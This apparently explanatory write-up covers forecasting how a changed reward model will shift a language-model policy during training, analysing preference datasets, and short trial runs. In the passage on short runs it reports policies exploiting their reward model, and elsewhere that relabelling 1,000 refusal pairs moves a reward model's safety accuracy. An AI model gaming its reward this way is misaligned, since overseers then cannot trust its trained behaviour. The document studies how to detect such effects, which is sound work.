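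To test the forecast, Wang and colleagues trained eight altered copies of a reward model, raising or lowering the reward for headers and bold text, list markers, closing summaries and lists of resources. A ninth copy, the control, kept the original preferences. They used each of the nine to continue training six versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter policy, and fixed every forecast before the runs began. Two of the altered models led to runaway answer length, so the main analysis covers the other six altered models. The forecast gave the right direction for all 20 changes on which the forecasts for the six policies agreed, and it explained 82% of the measured change in headers, list markers and length after 200 steps.

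The researchers also made forecasts from counterfactual pairs by deleting a feature from an answer and measuring how far the score fell. These forecasts explained only 50%, and almost all of the gap came from length, where they explained 7% compared with 84%. A reward model altered to favour headers may also give higher scores to the long answers in which headers usually appear. Deleting the headers doesn't reveal this, because the answer stays long. Counterfactual pairs are still the better way to find out which features a reward model rewards, but they can miss features that training will make more common.

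The forecast also worked for ordinary replacements, when Wang and colleagues switched to three other reward models trained on more data or from a different language model. With $\kappa$ fixed from the earlier runs, the forecast was right about all seven consistent directions and explained 66% of the change. All these results come from one small policy and from features that are common in its answers.

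### Comparing the preference data

If the new version was trained on new preference data, inspecting that data may explain a disagreement between the versions or reveal one that the samples missed. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for finding what a set of preference pairs rewards without choosing attributes in advance.

The method converts both answers in each pair into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and subtracts one list from the other. A sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild these differences from 32 features, about four of which are active for any pair. A language model then describes each feature after reading five pairs in which it is strong. The method checks these descriptions on 300 other pairs and discards any that don't fit. Finally, a regression estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of being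 chosen, after accounting for length.

The first two steps, which don't use the labels, show what Movva and colleagues call measurable preferences, the ways the two answers differ. The regression shows expressed preferences, the differences that people voted for or against. A developer can use the distinction to tell whether a new collection changed people's choices or only the kinds of answers they were given.

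Many preferences conflicted across seven public datasets. Refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 points in LMArena data, while complying with a violent or illegal request lowered it by 14 in HH-RLHF. Jokes helped an answer on Reddit but hurt it in HH-RLHF. Changing the proportions of these datasets in a reward model's training data could therefore shift the reward for refusals or jokes, even if every label stayed the same.

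Some of the associations could mislead a reward model. In the Community Alignment dataset, an emphasis on sustainability lowered an answer's chance of winning by 34 percentage points. Movva and colleagues read the examples and concluded that people disliked the emphasis because it was irrelevant to those prompts, but a reward model might learn to penalize sustainability even where it is relevant.

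They also showed that a small part of the data can control one kind of reward. After they reversed the labels on the 1,000 LMArena pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, a reward model's safety accuracy on RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, while its accuracy on the other domains did not clearly change.

The method uses only 32 features per dataset, so it suits broad preferences. The examples in the paper appear in 4 to 45% of pairs, so a brand in one pair per thousand is unlikely to get a feature. The features also represent the answers without the prompt, so it is hard to tell a bonus on shopping prompts from a bonus on all prompts. Counting how often each word appears only in the preferred answer, in both the old and new data, is cruder but more likely to work for rare words. Neither method helps if the developer changed the starting model but kept the same data.

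### What the comparison can miss

The comparison depends on what the policy already writes. If the name Tavrell appears in one of every 10,000 answers on average, a sample of 8,000 has a 45% chance of not containing it. A developer can add prompts likely to elicit the behaviour, or answers from other models, but then has to guess which behaviour to look for.

Even when a rare attribute appears, the forecast can badly underestimate how far it will spread, because the covariance formula is a linear approximation, whereas a KL-regularized optimum multiplies the attribute's odds. For an attribute in 0.1% of answers and a bonus six times the KL coefficient $\beta$, the linear approximation predicts a share of 0.7%, while the exact formula gives 28.8%.

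The incentive can also change as the policy does. Wang and colleagues sampled new answers from policies they had trained for 400 steps with a reduced reward for formatting, then recalculated the covariance. The incentive to remove formatting had doubled under a strong KL penalty but reversed under a weaker one. They don't know why it reversed, and they recommend repeating the comparison at a checkpoint during training.

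The comparison also cannot predict that a habit will spread from one prompt to another. Scoring answers written without ChatGPT's Nerdy prompt would have shown no change in reward, although mentions of goblins later spread to such answers too.

Flaws that both versions share, such as giving jargon the same excess credit, cancel out in the comparison. Finding them still requires an outside judge or a test with known right answers.

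A rehearsal takes little compute compared with training. With 500 prompts and 16 answers each, it requires 8,000 answers and 16,000 scores. Wang and colleagues' 54 main runs took about 770 GPU-hours, or 14 each, while all their sampling, scoring and reward model training together took under 100. Rarer attributes require more compute because they need larger samples. Finding 8 answers with an attribute that occurs once in 10,000 takes a sample of about 80,000.

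### A short training run as a last check

A developer can catch some of these effects by briefly training one disposable copy of the policy with the new reward model and another with the old one. Using the same starting point, prompts and random seed for both makes it easier to trace a difference to the reward model. The developer can then track how often each attribute appears in answers to prompts inside and outside the suspected slice, along with each copy's KL divergence from the starting policy.

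Short training runs can give a misleading ranking of reward models. Wang and colleagues ranked their six altered reward models by how much training widened the gap between the original reward model's scores and those of two stronger ones. A widening gap is a sign that the policy is exploiting its reward. The ranking after about 25 steps had a correlation of −0.77 with the ranking after 200, so a developer who stopped early would have ranked the models in nearly the reverse order. Six models is a small sample, but the late ranking also contradicted the early one in two further batches. The order of the three ordinary replacements stayed the same.

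A run of this kind does not count as testing before optimization, because the reward has already changed a policy's weights. The developer sees the combined effect of the reward model, the algorithm and the settings, and will notice a habit only once it has become common enough. The developer should also discard the copies and keep their answers out of later fine-tuning data, since reused answers are one way the goblins could have spread.
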